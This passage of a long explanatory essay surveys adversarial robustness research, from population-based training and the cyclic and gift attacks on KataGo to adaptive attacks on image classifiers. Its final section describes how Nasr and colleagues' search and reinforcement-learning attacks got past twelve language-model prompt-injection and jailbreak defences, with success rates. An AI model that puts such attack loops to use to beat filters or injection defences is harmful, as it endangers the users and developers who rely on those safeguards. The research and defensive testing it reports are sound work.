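Czempin and Gleave removed both of these limitations. They gave every opponent as much training as the defender, and they tested each finished defender with attackers trained from scratch against it. Their method, a form of *population-based training*, first trains each of n opponents against the frozen defender, then trains the defender against all n frozen opponents, and repeats. The opponents have the same design and goal, and differ only in their random starting points.

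In each setting they trained five defenders for 25 million timesteps and attacked each with three new attackers, which could train for up to 50 million. They counted the timesteps until the attacker did better than the defender on average. This is a low bar because a slight advantage is enough.

Czempin and Gleave first used laser tag, changed so that a player who is hit loses a point. Against defenders trained by self-play, attackers needed on average fewer than 15 million timesteps to succeed for the first time, though some of these defenders were hard to beat and others were easy. They then trained defenders against 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. The time to a first success generally rose with the number of opponents, although the results were noisy and each further increase helped less. Against defenders trained with 80 opponents, attackers needed almost twice as long as against those trained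 by self-play.

Training one defender and n opponents for the same length of time takes n + 1 times as many timesteps as training the defender alone. The defender and 80 opponents each trained for 25 million timesteps, or just over 2 billion in total. The opponents can train in parallel, but this 81-fold increase in training slightly less than doubled the attacker's work.

The protection also did not last. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained defenders on average, while attackers facing the self-play defenders got worse on average after about 20 million timesteps. Self-play therefore looked more robust by the end of the test. Czempin and Gleave suspect that attackers learn less steadily against self-play defenders, in which case a more stable attack might reverse the result.

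Their second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, one of which is the target. One player knows which and tries to get close to it. The other has to work out the target by watching and tries to keep the first player away. At first the researchers couldn't find a successful attack on either player. Then they let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game. An ideal player would ignore an opponent's messages, but with 50 or more possible messages, attackers in the informed role did almost twice as well as the ordinary opponent. With only ten, the attack failed.

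In Simple Push, after 25 million timesteps, new attackers did no better against population-trained defenders than the defenders' own training opponents had. After 50 million, they did slightly better. Defenders trained against 2 opponents were about as robust as those trained against 16. Czempin and Gleave think a small population was enough because Simple Push allows only a few broad strategies, whereas laser tag can be played in many ways.

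All the attackers were trained by a single method, much like the one used to train the defender's practice opponents. An attacker that searches differently might find weaknesses that all the practice opponents missed.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar trained against opponents with different roles, whereas the opponents in the populations described so far all had the same goal. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which each player builds an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. Players choose one of three races, each with its own units and buildings. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe AlphaStar's training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

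All the agents began by imitating human games and then improved by reinforcement learning in a *league*. At intervals, the league saved a frozen copy of each agent as a permanent opponent, and by the end it held almost 900. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) explains which agents train against which:

- *Main agents*, one for each race, train against themselves and all the frozen players. These are the agents that the developers intend to use.
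- *Main exploiters* train only against the main agents and look for their current weaknesses.
- *League exploiters* train against all the frozen players and look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

Exploiters can go back to imitating humans whenever they add a copy of themselves to the league, which makes them more likely to find new strategies. A main exploiter can rely on a trick that would fail against anyone else, because its purpose is to train the main agent to handle that trick. The main agent therefore trains against an adaptive attacker, and the saved copies make it less likely to forget how to handle old attacks.

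AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. According to DeepMind (2019), it played on the official server under the same conditions as human players. This is strong evidence of skill against a varied population of people, but it is closer to a tournament result than to a best-response test. A ladder rating averages over many opponents, and none of them had millions of practice games against a frozen copy of AlphaStar.

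The three roles do not guarantee a varied league either. *TStarBot-X* (2020) copied the design with five agents, one main agent and two exploiters of each kind. Its agent kept improving, but the paper reports that the league's strategies were significantly limited in both variety and strength.

### Testing a league with a new attacker

Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran the missing test in *FightLadder*, using a smaller league for the fighting game *Street Fighter II*. They started with an agent trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent, which follows a script. They continued its training in several ways, froze the highest-rated agents from each method, and trained a new attacker against each frozen agent until the attacker stopped improving.

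The table gives results for the starting agent and four of the five methods. Ratings use the Elo system from chess, and each cell covers the agents on the left and right of the screen. The attackers' win rates have margins of up to 5 percentage points.

| Opponents in training | Rating, left / right | Attacker's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted opponent only | – | 99% / 99% |
| One opponent learning at the same time | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
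| Past versions (fictitious self-play) | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The first row shows that, in this game, practice against a fixed script gave an agent almost no resistance to an attacker trained against that agent.

Training in the league made the agent far better against other agents but not noticeably harder to exploit. The left-hand league agent's Elo rating is 518 points higher than that of the right-hand agent trained with one opponent, which means it should win about 95% of games between them. However, a new attacker beat the league agent in 94% of games and the agent trained with one opponent in 91%.

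Training within the league also seems to have worked as intended. Partway through training, the main exploiter beat all the older versions of the main agent it trained against, while the newest main agent beat nearly every agent on the other side, including the exploiters. It had fixed the weaknesses that its own league had found, but a new attacker later found more. Human testers also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as crouching in defence and throwing a well-timed low kick.

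These agents were not very strong, and the game's scripted opponents still beat most of them. AlphaStar's league was much larger, so its agents may have been harder to exploit. Each attacker trained until it stopped improving, so the win rates don't measure whether the league slowed the attackers down.

### Training opponents decide whom an agent beats

More recently, *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) varied the mixture of opponents within a league while training agents to play *Exploding Kittens*, a card game in which players try to avoid drawing a card that eliminates them. As in AlphaStar, the league gives more weight to evenly matched opponents. An opponent's weight is x(1 − x), where x is the agent's average recent result against that opponent, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The weight is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for an opponent the agent beats 90% of the time.

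Saved copies of the agent came to dominate this league. In one version, Ananda Kumar therefore required at least 40% of opponent choices to come from a fixed group: a random player, a rule-based program and agents trained earlier by other methods. By the end of training, almost 60% of the agent's games were against this group. The version without the rule was otherwise the same.

The rule helped against opponents the agents hadn't trained against. Two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, won 7.3% of their games against agents trained with the rule, compared with 14.8% against agents trained without it. The random player and the rule-based program also did worse against agents trained with the rule, but both had been among the training opponents. In a playoff among the 20 strongest trained agents, however, agents trained with the rule finished 17.7th on average, compared with 14th for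 those trained without it. Agents from the most successful version, which had copied several stages of a single algorithm before joining its league, finished 5.4th on average.

Each version rests on one set of starting conditions, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, across all 20 agents, ranking high in the playoff did not correlate with doing well against the language models. The agents also had no single order of strength, because 15% of the possible groups of three beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A developer who reports a single rating for such an agent is in effect choosing which opponents it should resist. None of the opponents in these tests trained against the finished agents, so the results don't show how either version would fare against an adaptive attacker.

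Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, found a similar benefit from a growing list of opponents in *Core War*, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. A language model wrote and revised the programs. Each program developed against a single opponent beat only about 28% of the human-written test programs, though as a group they could beat or draw with 283 of the 294. When each new program had to face all the previous winners, later programs beat a wider range of human-written ones. Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike. However, the human-written programs were a fixed set, and behaviour shared across many runs could give a purpose-built attacker a predictable target.

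### Delay or immunity

These experiments suggest that training against a larger population of opponents delays successful attacks. It improved results against unfamiliar opponents in almost every experiment, and in laser tag it made a new attacker take longer to succeed. But no population produced a defender that withstood every attacker. The closest was in Simple Push, where attackers gained only a small advantage after training for twice as long as the defender.

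PSRO's run on rock-paper-scissors suggests why. The defender became safe only when its set contained every strategy it needed and an exact search could find nothing better. Adding strategies before then had not helped. The number of opponents is therefore a poor measure of protection. Eighty opponents that differ only in their random starting points may use just a few distinct strategies between them. Czempin and Gleave suggest that fewer opponents might be enough if developers trained them to be as different from one another as possible.

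Delaying an attacker helps more when her access to the agent is limited. Czempin and Gleave note that developers can limit how often anyone may query an agent. If a seller can approach the chair-buying agent only a few hundred times before the company notices, doubling the number of attempts she needs may put an attack out of reach. The delay matters much less if she can practise on a copy of the agent or sell a successful script to other sellers. Because the agent doesn't change, a successful attack keeps working until the developers retrain it. Retraining forces the attacker to search again, and researchers have tried repeated rounds of it in Go, but each round adds to the training developers must do.

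Czempin and Gleave leave open how many opponents a complex task would need. If the number grows with the number of situations an agent might face, the method soon becomes impractical. They think it more likely depends on the number of broad strategies available, which can be small even in a visually complex game. Two opponents were enough in Simple Push, but 80 were too few in laser tag, and both games are much simpler than a negotiation in English.

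## Go: KataGo's defences against the cyclic attack

The agents in laser tag and *Street Fighter II* were not especially strong, so a much better player might be harder to exploit. KataGo, a free Go program, is far stronger than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. KataGo's developers then trained the program to withstand the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked the improved versions, along with two further defences they had built themselves.

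### How the attack works

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

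The cyclic attack tricks KataGo into losing a large group in the shape of a ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, shows games that go roughly like this:

1. The attacker builds a small group in a place where KataGo will surround it.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few empty points beside it and no means of defence. It plays elsewhere instead.
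5. The attacker fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures it, which decides the game.

For most of a game that it loses to the cyclic attack, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. This estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur in KataGo's position would find the right defence almost every time.

### Training an attacker against a frozen KataGo

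KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses both to explore how the game might continue. Researchers measure search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. According to Tseng and colleagues, one of the versions they attacked needs at least 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

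KataGo learned by self-play. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker in much the same way, with three changes:

- The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.
- When the attacker searched ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's moves from its own network, but this attacker plays nothing like KataGo.
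- Training began against an early, weak version of KataGo, since an attacker that always loses learns slowly. Once the attacker won often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to the latest version with more and more search.

The attacker could query the network on any position but had no access to its weights. During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

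The first attacker trained this way won with a much simpler trick, getting KataGo to pass too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after 0.13% as much training as KataGo. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained another attacker against the patched program, and the new attacker found the cyclic attack.

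Against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, the cyclic attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a high-end home computer. The attacker needed 2,223 GPU-days of training, where a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day. Wang and colleagues estimate that this is 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training used more compute, which lowers the share to 10%.

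The attacker beats KataGo but plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. It therefore wins by exploiting a weakness in KataGo, and not because the researchers found a more efficient way to train a strong player.

Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. These rates are low partly because the attacker planned as if it were facing KataGo. People could adjust the attack more easily. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. They even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally let a human professional beat any opponent. Others have since used the attack by hand against at least four other programs.

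### Practice on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. They later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This training was enough to stop the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against KataGo playing with only 32 visits per move.

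Wang and colleagues also found signs that training on cyclic positions had changed the relevant part of KataGo's network. They compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, but a few channels in the 26th differed sharply. The training had altered those same channels.

The defence still failed when the attacker resumed its training. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training against versions of KataGo with the new practice, the attacker won 47% of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then tested versions with more than twice as much practice on such positions. They report that the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92% after further training, which used 8% as much compute as the defence. The attacker still captured rings, by a slightly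 different method.

They also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. To encourage a different strategy, they started training from an early copy of the original attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. The resulting attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, and training it took 6% as much compute as KataGo's own training.

In this *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. But the rules forbid recapturing because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo makes this mistake although it trained with the rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The same shape comes up fairly often in normal games, where it is almost always harmless. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary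 of the research, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, suggests that the network learned to treat it as always harmless. He notes that the network's predictions for these positions don't change when the rule does.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and from a recent cyclic attacker to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic attacker against the May version for 293 GPU-days. It learned to create a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 visits. It was still improving when they stopped training it.

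### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had added new attacks to the training as people found them. Tseng and colleagues wondered whether a systematic version of this process would eventually run out of attacks to find. They started with the original KataGo and the original cyclic attacker, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the defender, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results stop improving.
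2. Freeze the defender and train the attacker against it, until the attacker wins most games at a chosen level of search or uses up its compute budget.

In each round, the defender with 256 visits soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training with, though it rarely reached 100%. It also kept what it had learned, because its training data still included games from every earlier round. The final defender beat all eight earlier attackers, but a ninth attacker, trained against this final defender, won 59% of their games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

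Because an outsider would not have had access to the eight intermediate defenders, Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh attacker, again starting from the early copy that had not learned the cyclic attack. It found another way to capture a ring, in which it left many of its own stones one move from capture. At 512 visits it won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the compute that had gone into training the defender. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and its training had stopped making progress.

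A failed attack can make a defender look more robust than it is. In the nine rounds, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the defenders they had trained against, but the ninth attacker later beat all three defenders. The researchers conclude that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training, and that these defenders were no harder to exploit than the final one.

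The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the final defender.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails on a large ring. A *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, can relate distant points directly.

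Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go entirely through self-play. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. But even at 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of games to a cyclic attacker that had received extra training against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer.

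*ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The network significantly reduced the success rate of the cyclic attack, which had averaged 70%. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable, and note that the test used a set of cyclic positions from the earlier research. New attackers trained against the other defences defeated them, but nobody in this test trained one against the new network.

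### Why blocking one attack didn't block the next

Over the nine rounds, training the defender to resist fixed attacks took one-eighteenth as much compute as finding those attacks. Yet most of the new attacks that worked reliably were still cyclic. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the attacker's stones inside them. To a human these differences are subtle and hardly affect how difficult the attack is to stop, but the defender often failed to apply what it had learned about one ring to another.

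In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu argues that there are a huge number of cyclic positions. The ring of stones may have a large eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be safe, doomed or undecided. The ring may also be racing to capture another group before being captured itself, and these features can combine. Capturing races without rings are just as varied, but KataGo trains on many of them in self-play. Rings are rare there, and what the network learns about other groups doesn't carry over to them well enough.

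Wu also explains that once an attacker finds one or two rings that work, it has no reason to look for others, so a developer who trains on its games gets thousands of examples of much the same attack. This resembles the earlier problem, in which the training opponents all shared a few strategies, but here the opponents are strong and the developers know which general weakness they are trying to fix.

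Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play itself may cause the weakness, since both players have the same strength and judge positions the same way. A player won't learn to defend a ring if its opponent doesn't know how to attack one. This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. The transformer result only makes convolutional networks a less likely cause, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem.

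### Three ways to measure robustness

A Go program could be robust in several senses, and Tseng and colleagues use three measures.

*Human robustness* means that an opponent can't make the program lose through mistakes that a competent human would avoid. Suppose an observer who knows where the program will go wrong lets a human take over there for a few moves. The program fails the test if the human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally turn the loss into a win. All the defended programs failed. Against the cyclic attacks, the human only has to capture the group inside the ring, and against the gift attack, only has to avoid giving away the stones.

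*Training-compute robustness* is the amount of compute someone needs to train a successful attacker. For a defender π and a required win rate w, it can be written as

C(π, w) = the least training compute that produces an attacker winning at least a share w of its games against π

The attacker may use no more compute per move than the defender does. An experiment can only give an upper limit on C, because nobody can try every possible training method and a better one might need less compute. For example, the fresh attacker trained for 1,401 GPU-days and won 81% of its games against the final defender at 512 visits, so C for that win rate and defender setting is at most 1,401 GPU-days. Even without an experiment, C for a 50% win rate can't exceed the compute used to train the defender, because a copy of the defender wins half its games against the original.

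*Inference-compute robustness* measures how quickly a defender overcomes an attack as the defender searches more. The researchers also had each defender play a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. To beat the strongest cyclic attackers, the defenders had to increase their search more than they did to beat their own copies. They did better against the gift attack and the fresh cyclic attacker, which both became much less effective as the defenders searched more.

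### Did the defences at least raise the cost?

The table gives the main results from Tseng and colleagues. Where it lists two visit counts, the two win rates are in the same order. The last column is the attacker's total training compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, divided by the defender's total.

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Share of defender's compute |
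|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% | 26% |
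| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh cyclic | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences made attacks harder but not impossible, and the table partly supports this. At 4,096 visits, no attacker did as well against a defended KataGo as the original attacker had against the original KataGo. The nine rounds gave the clearest protection. The original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended program at high search, whereas the fresh attacker stopped making progress. Another attacker, which started from the fully trained original and won 91% of games at 512 visits, also stopped making progress.

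But this protection depended on the defender searching a lot. With only 256 visits per move, the final defender lost more than 60% of games to the fresh attacker once that attacker had trained for about 500 GPU-days. The original attacker had needed more training than that to learn to exploit the original KataGo. A user who can't run 4,096 visits per move would have gained little from the nine rounds.

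The results don't show that practice on hand-made positions made KataGo steadily harder to exploit either. Wang and colleagues had thought that much more of this practice might eventually make exploiting KataGo impractical. Yet the attackers' win rates at 4,096 visits rose from 47% in May 2023 to 65% in December and 75% the following May. The researchers changed their attack settings over that period, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to exploit. Still, any benefit from the extra practice was too small to offset the improvements in the attack.

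The last column is also easy to misread, because most of KataGo's training went into playing Go well rather than resisting attacks. The final defender's training took about 6,600 GPU-days more than the original KataGo's, and most of that increase went into finding attacks. The fresh attacker's 1,401 GPU-days are 5% of the defender's total training but about 21% of the increase. The 21% figure is more useful to a developer deciding whether to add the defence.

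The transformer's 467% makes the attack look compute-intensive for the opposite reason. The transformer had been trained for only 563 GPU-days, and most of the attacker's compute went into the old cyclic attacker it started from. The additional training took about 410 GPU-days, which is still 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. This experiment therefore shows that a transformer can have the weakness, but not that exploiting it takes little compute.

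An attacker who starts from an older attack needs much less compute than the figures in the table. The attack that beat the May 2024 version needed only 293 GPU-days of new training, less than 1% of KataGo's total. Human experts can also copy several of the attacks by hand once a program has found them, without further compute. *Adversarial policies in Go* notes, however, that the gift attack is difficult for humans to learn and requires more precision as KataGo searches more.

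Defences that make an attack harder to develop help against an attacker who has to start from scratch and faces a program with plenty of time to search, but they help much less against one who can start from an earlier attack.

### Proposed remedies

Tseng and colleagues think it may be possible to make a Go program fully robust by training it on enough different attacks, since defending against a known attack takes little compute. The obstacle is the compute needed to find the attacks, so they suggest looking for faster methods, such as latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal activity instead of searching for complete attacks. Wu's account of the many kinds of ring gives some reason to doubt this approach, because training on more attacks helps only if they cover most kinds of ring or the network starts to generalise between them.

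Another option is to replace ordinary self-play with a method that might discover cyclic attacks during training and remove the weakness. One candidate is PSRO, which adds best responses to a growing set of strategies. Another is the method behind DeepNash, a program that learned the board game Stratego by approximating an equilibrium. Neither method has a proof of security for a game as large as Go, and the experiments with smaller leagues give mixed evidence on whether a wider range of opponents is enough.

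The researchers also propose updating the defender while attackers are still learning to exploit it. This might work better for an online service, whose operator can see how people use it, than for a program that anyone can download and study in private.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to fix particular misjudgements continued through 2025. The KataGo project released strong new networks in March and April 2026, and transformer-based networks followed that summer. AI Sensei, a service that uses KataGo to analyse people's games, reports in *Transformers are here* that these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights at about the same speed.

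Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against newly trained cyclic attackers. The networks are much stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained, and KataGo's training data has included positions from the 2024 attacks, so they may easily withstand the old attackers. But earlier versions also withstood old attackers easily and then lost to new ones.

KataGo lost a match in July 2026, apparently to ordinary good play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game, Shin avoided complicated fights and steadily built territory. Most observers had expected KataGo to win despite Shin's head start. By contrast, the researcher who had learned the cyclic attack beat an earlier KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start.

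## Twelve language-model defences retested with adaptive attacks

KataGo's developers repeatedly trained it to stop known attacks, but it kept losing to new ones. Researchers working on image classifiers had run into the same problem years earlier and found a partial solution.

### The precedent in image classification

An image classifier is a neural network that labels pictures. An attacker can often make it mislabel a picture by changing each pixel so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Researchers call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. To make one, attackers usually compute the network's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. A one-step attack computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by the full permitted amount. An iterative attack takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time.

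One-step attacks need little computation, so developers first used them to train large classifiers. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues retested such a classifier in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). It mislabelled 26.6% of pictures under the attack used in its training, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary classifier. When they added a small random step before the same attack, its error rate rose to 64.8%. Training had mostly distorted the gradient near each picture, so the one-step attack produced weak alterations.

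Tramèr and colleagues then tried something closer to a fixed library, adding to the training data alterations computed on other networks that no longer changed. This helped against alterations borrowed from networks outside the training set, lowering the worst error rate from 34.5% to 27.0%. It didn't help against an attacker who could compute gradients on the defended network. They also proved a limit on the error from a future borrowed attack if it is not "much stronger", on average, than the attacks in training. An attacker who optimises against the finished network is likely to break that condition.

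A 2017 contest had the same gap between average and worst-case results as the rock-paper-scissors matches. The winning defence labelled 95.3% of pictures correctly on average across the submitted attacks, but only 11.8% against some of them.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran a new iterative attack against the current network at every step of training. Let θ be the network's weights, x a picture, y its correct label, δ an alteration from the permitted set S, and L the loss, a measure of the network's error. Their training looks for the weights that solve

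min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's best response to the current network on that picture. A fixed library replaces that response with a few alterations chosen in advance.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 256 brightness levels. The network labelled 45.8% of the photographs correctly under the strongest attack tested. On unaltered photographs it scored 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network trained only on ordinary photographs. A network for handwritten digits scored 89.3% under attack, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the alterations were slightly larger than those in training.

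Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and could not lower the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for it. They examined nine defences from one conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the network robust, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

Another of the nine, cascade adversarial training, closely resembles training on stored attacks. Its developers generated adversarial examples on one network, then trained a second network on those examples and on quick one-step attacks. The second network had 16% accuracy under attack, compared with over 70% for the method of Mądry and colleagues with alterations of the same size. The two methods differed in other ways, so the stored examples may not explain the whole gap.

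Attacking the network during training does not help much if the attack is weak. One defence reached 80% accuracy against the iterative attack used in its training, but Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 30% with a better attack.

Testing defences with adaptive attacks then became standard, though developers often did it poorly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that training against an iterative attack still makes models robust in practice, but that it scales poorly to larger models, reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures and does not protect against other types of attack.

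### Four kinds of language-model defence

Nasr and colleagues argue that developers of language-model defences have repeated the early mistakes by testing mostly on stored attacks or weak generic ones. In October 2025 they published new attacks on twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some of these defences address prompt injection, and others address *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get content that the model's developer has forbidden.

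The twelve defences fall into four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks off trusted text from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO uses an optimised protective prompt.
- **Training on attacks.** StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model to ignore injected instructions, and Circuit Breakers trains it to withstand jailbreaks.
- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector to block suspicious text.
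- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that injected text is likely to disturb. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the untrusted text.

### The attack loop

All the attacks repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose one or more attack texts.
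2. Score each text by trying it on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising texts.
4. Use the results to update how the next texts are produced.

In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacking model makes five attempts per session and sees the response and a score after each. Training adjusts its weights over 32 sessions for each test case. In the search version, one language model rewrites promising earlier texts and another grades the results from 1 to 10. This version is limited to 800 queries to the defended system. The researchers also used a gradient-based attack on RPO and ran a contest for human attackers.

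For each defence, the researchers chose the attack that seemed most likely to beat it, and they checked the successful attacks by hand. The checks matter because automated attacks sometimes produce text that scores higher without achieving the attack's goal.

### Defences trained on existing attacks

StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers are the most direct test of whether resistance to a fixed set of attacks carries over to adaptive ones. Their developers trained the models on attacks produced by a mixture of hand-written rules and optimisation, hoping the models would learn to resist other attacks.

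Adaptive attacks got past all twelve defences. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat StruQ in every case tested and succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers on a set of harmful requests. The stored attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated office and travel tasks, had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, while the search attack reached 96% within 800 queries.

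MetaSecAlign is the most informative of the three, because Nasr and colleagues also ran the same attacks on Llama-3.3 70B, the model it was built from. The table gives their own results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, including a new run of one stored attack. The medians cover only the scenarios where the search succeeded. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when not under attack.

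| Model | Defence | Stored attack | Search, up to 800 queries | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign training | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
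| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |

MetaSecAlign's training cut the stored attack's success rate to a seventh, but it barely changed the outcome of the search. It did slow the attacker, raising the median number of queries from 14 to 37. Larger populations of opponents produced a similar delay in laser tag. For the company buying chairs, however, a seller who needs 37 attempts is almost as much of a threat as one who needs 14.

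MetaSecAlign's training examples did not involve the software tools that an AgentDojo agent uses, so part of its failure could come from the change of setting. But the change can't explain the whole failure, because the model resisted the stored attack well in the same setting.

Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy in the search's successful texts that was completely new to the research literature or the internet. A defence may therefore fail against a known kind of manipulation if the attacker keeps adjusting it to the model. Similarly, most of the later attacks on KataGo still captured a ring of stones.

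### Prompts, filters and secret checks

Prompting defences did no better. With Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, the stored attack's success rate was as low as 1%, while the search attack's exceeded 95%. The stored attack's rate depended on the model, though. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced it only from 30% to 28%, so there was little resistance to carry over. RPO's developers had optimised its prompt against earlier jailbreaks, but the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in 98% of cases.

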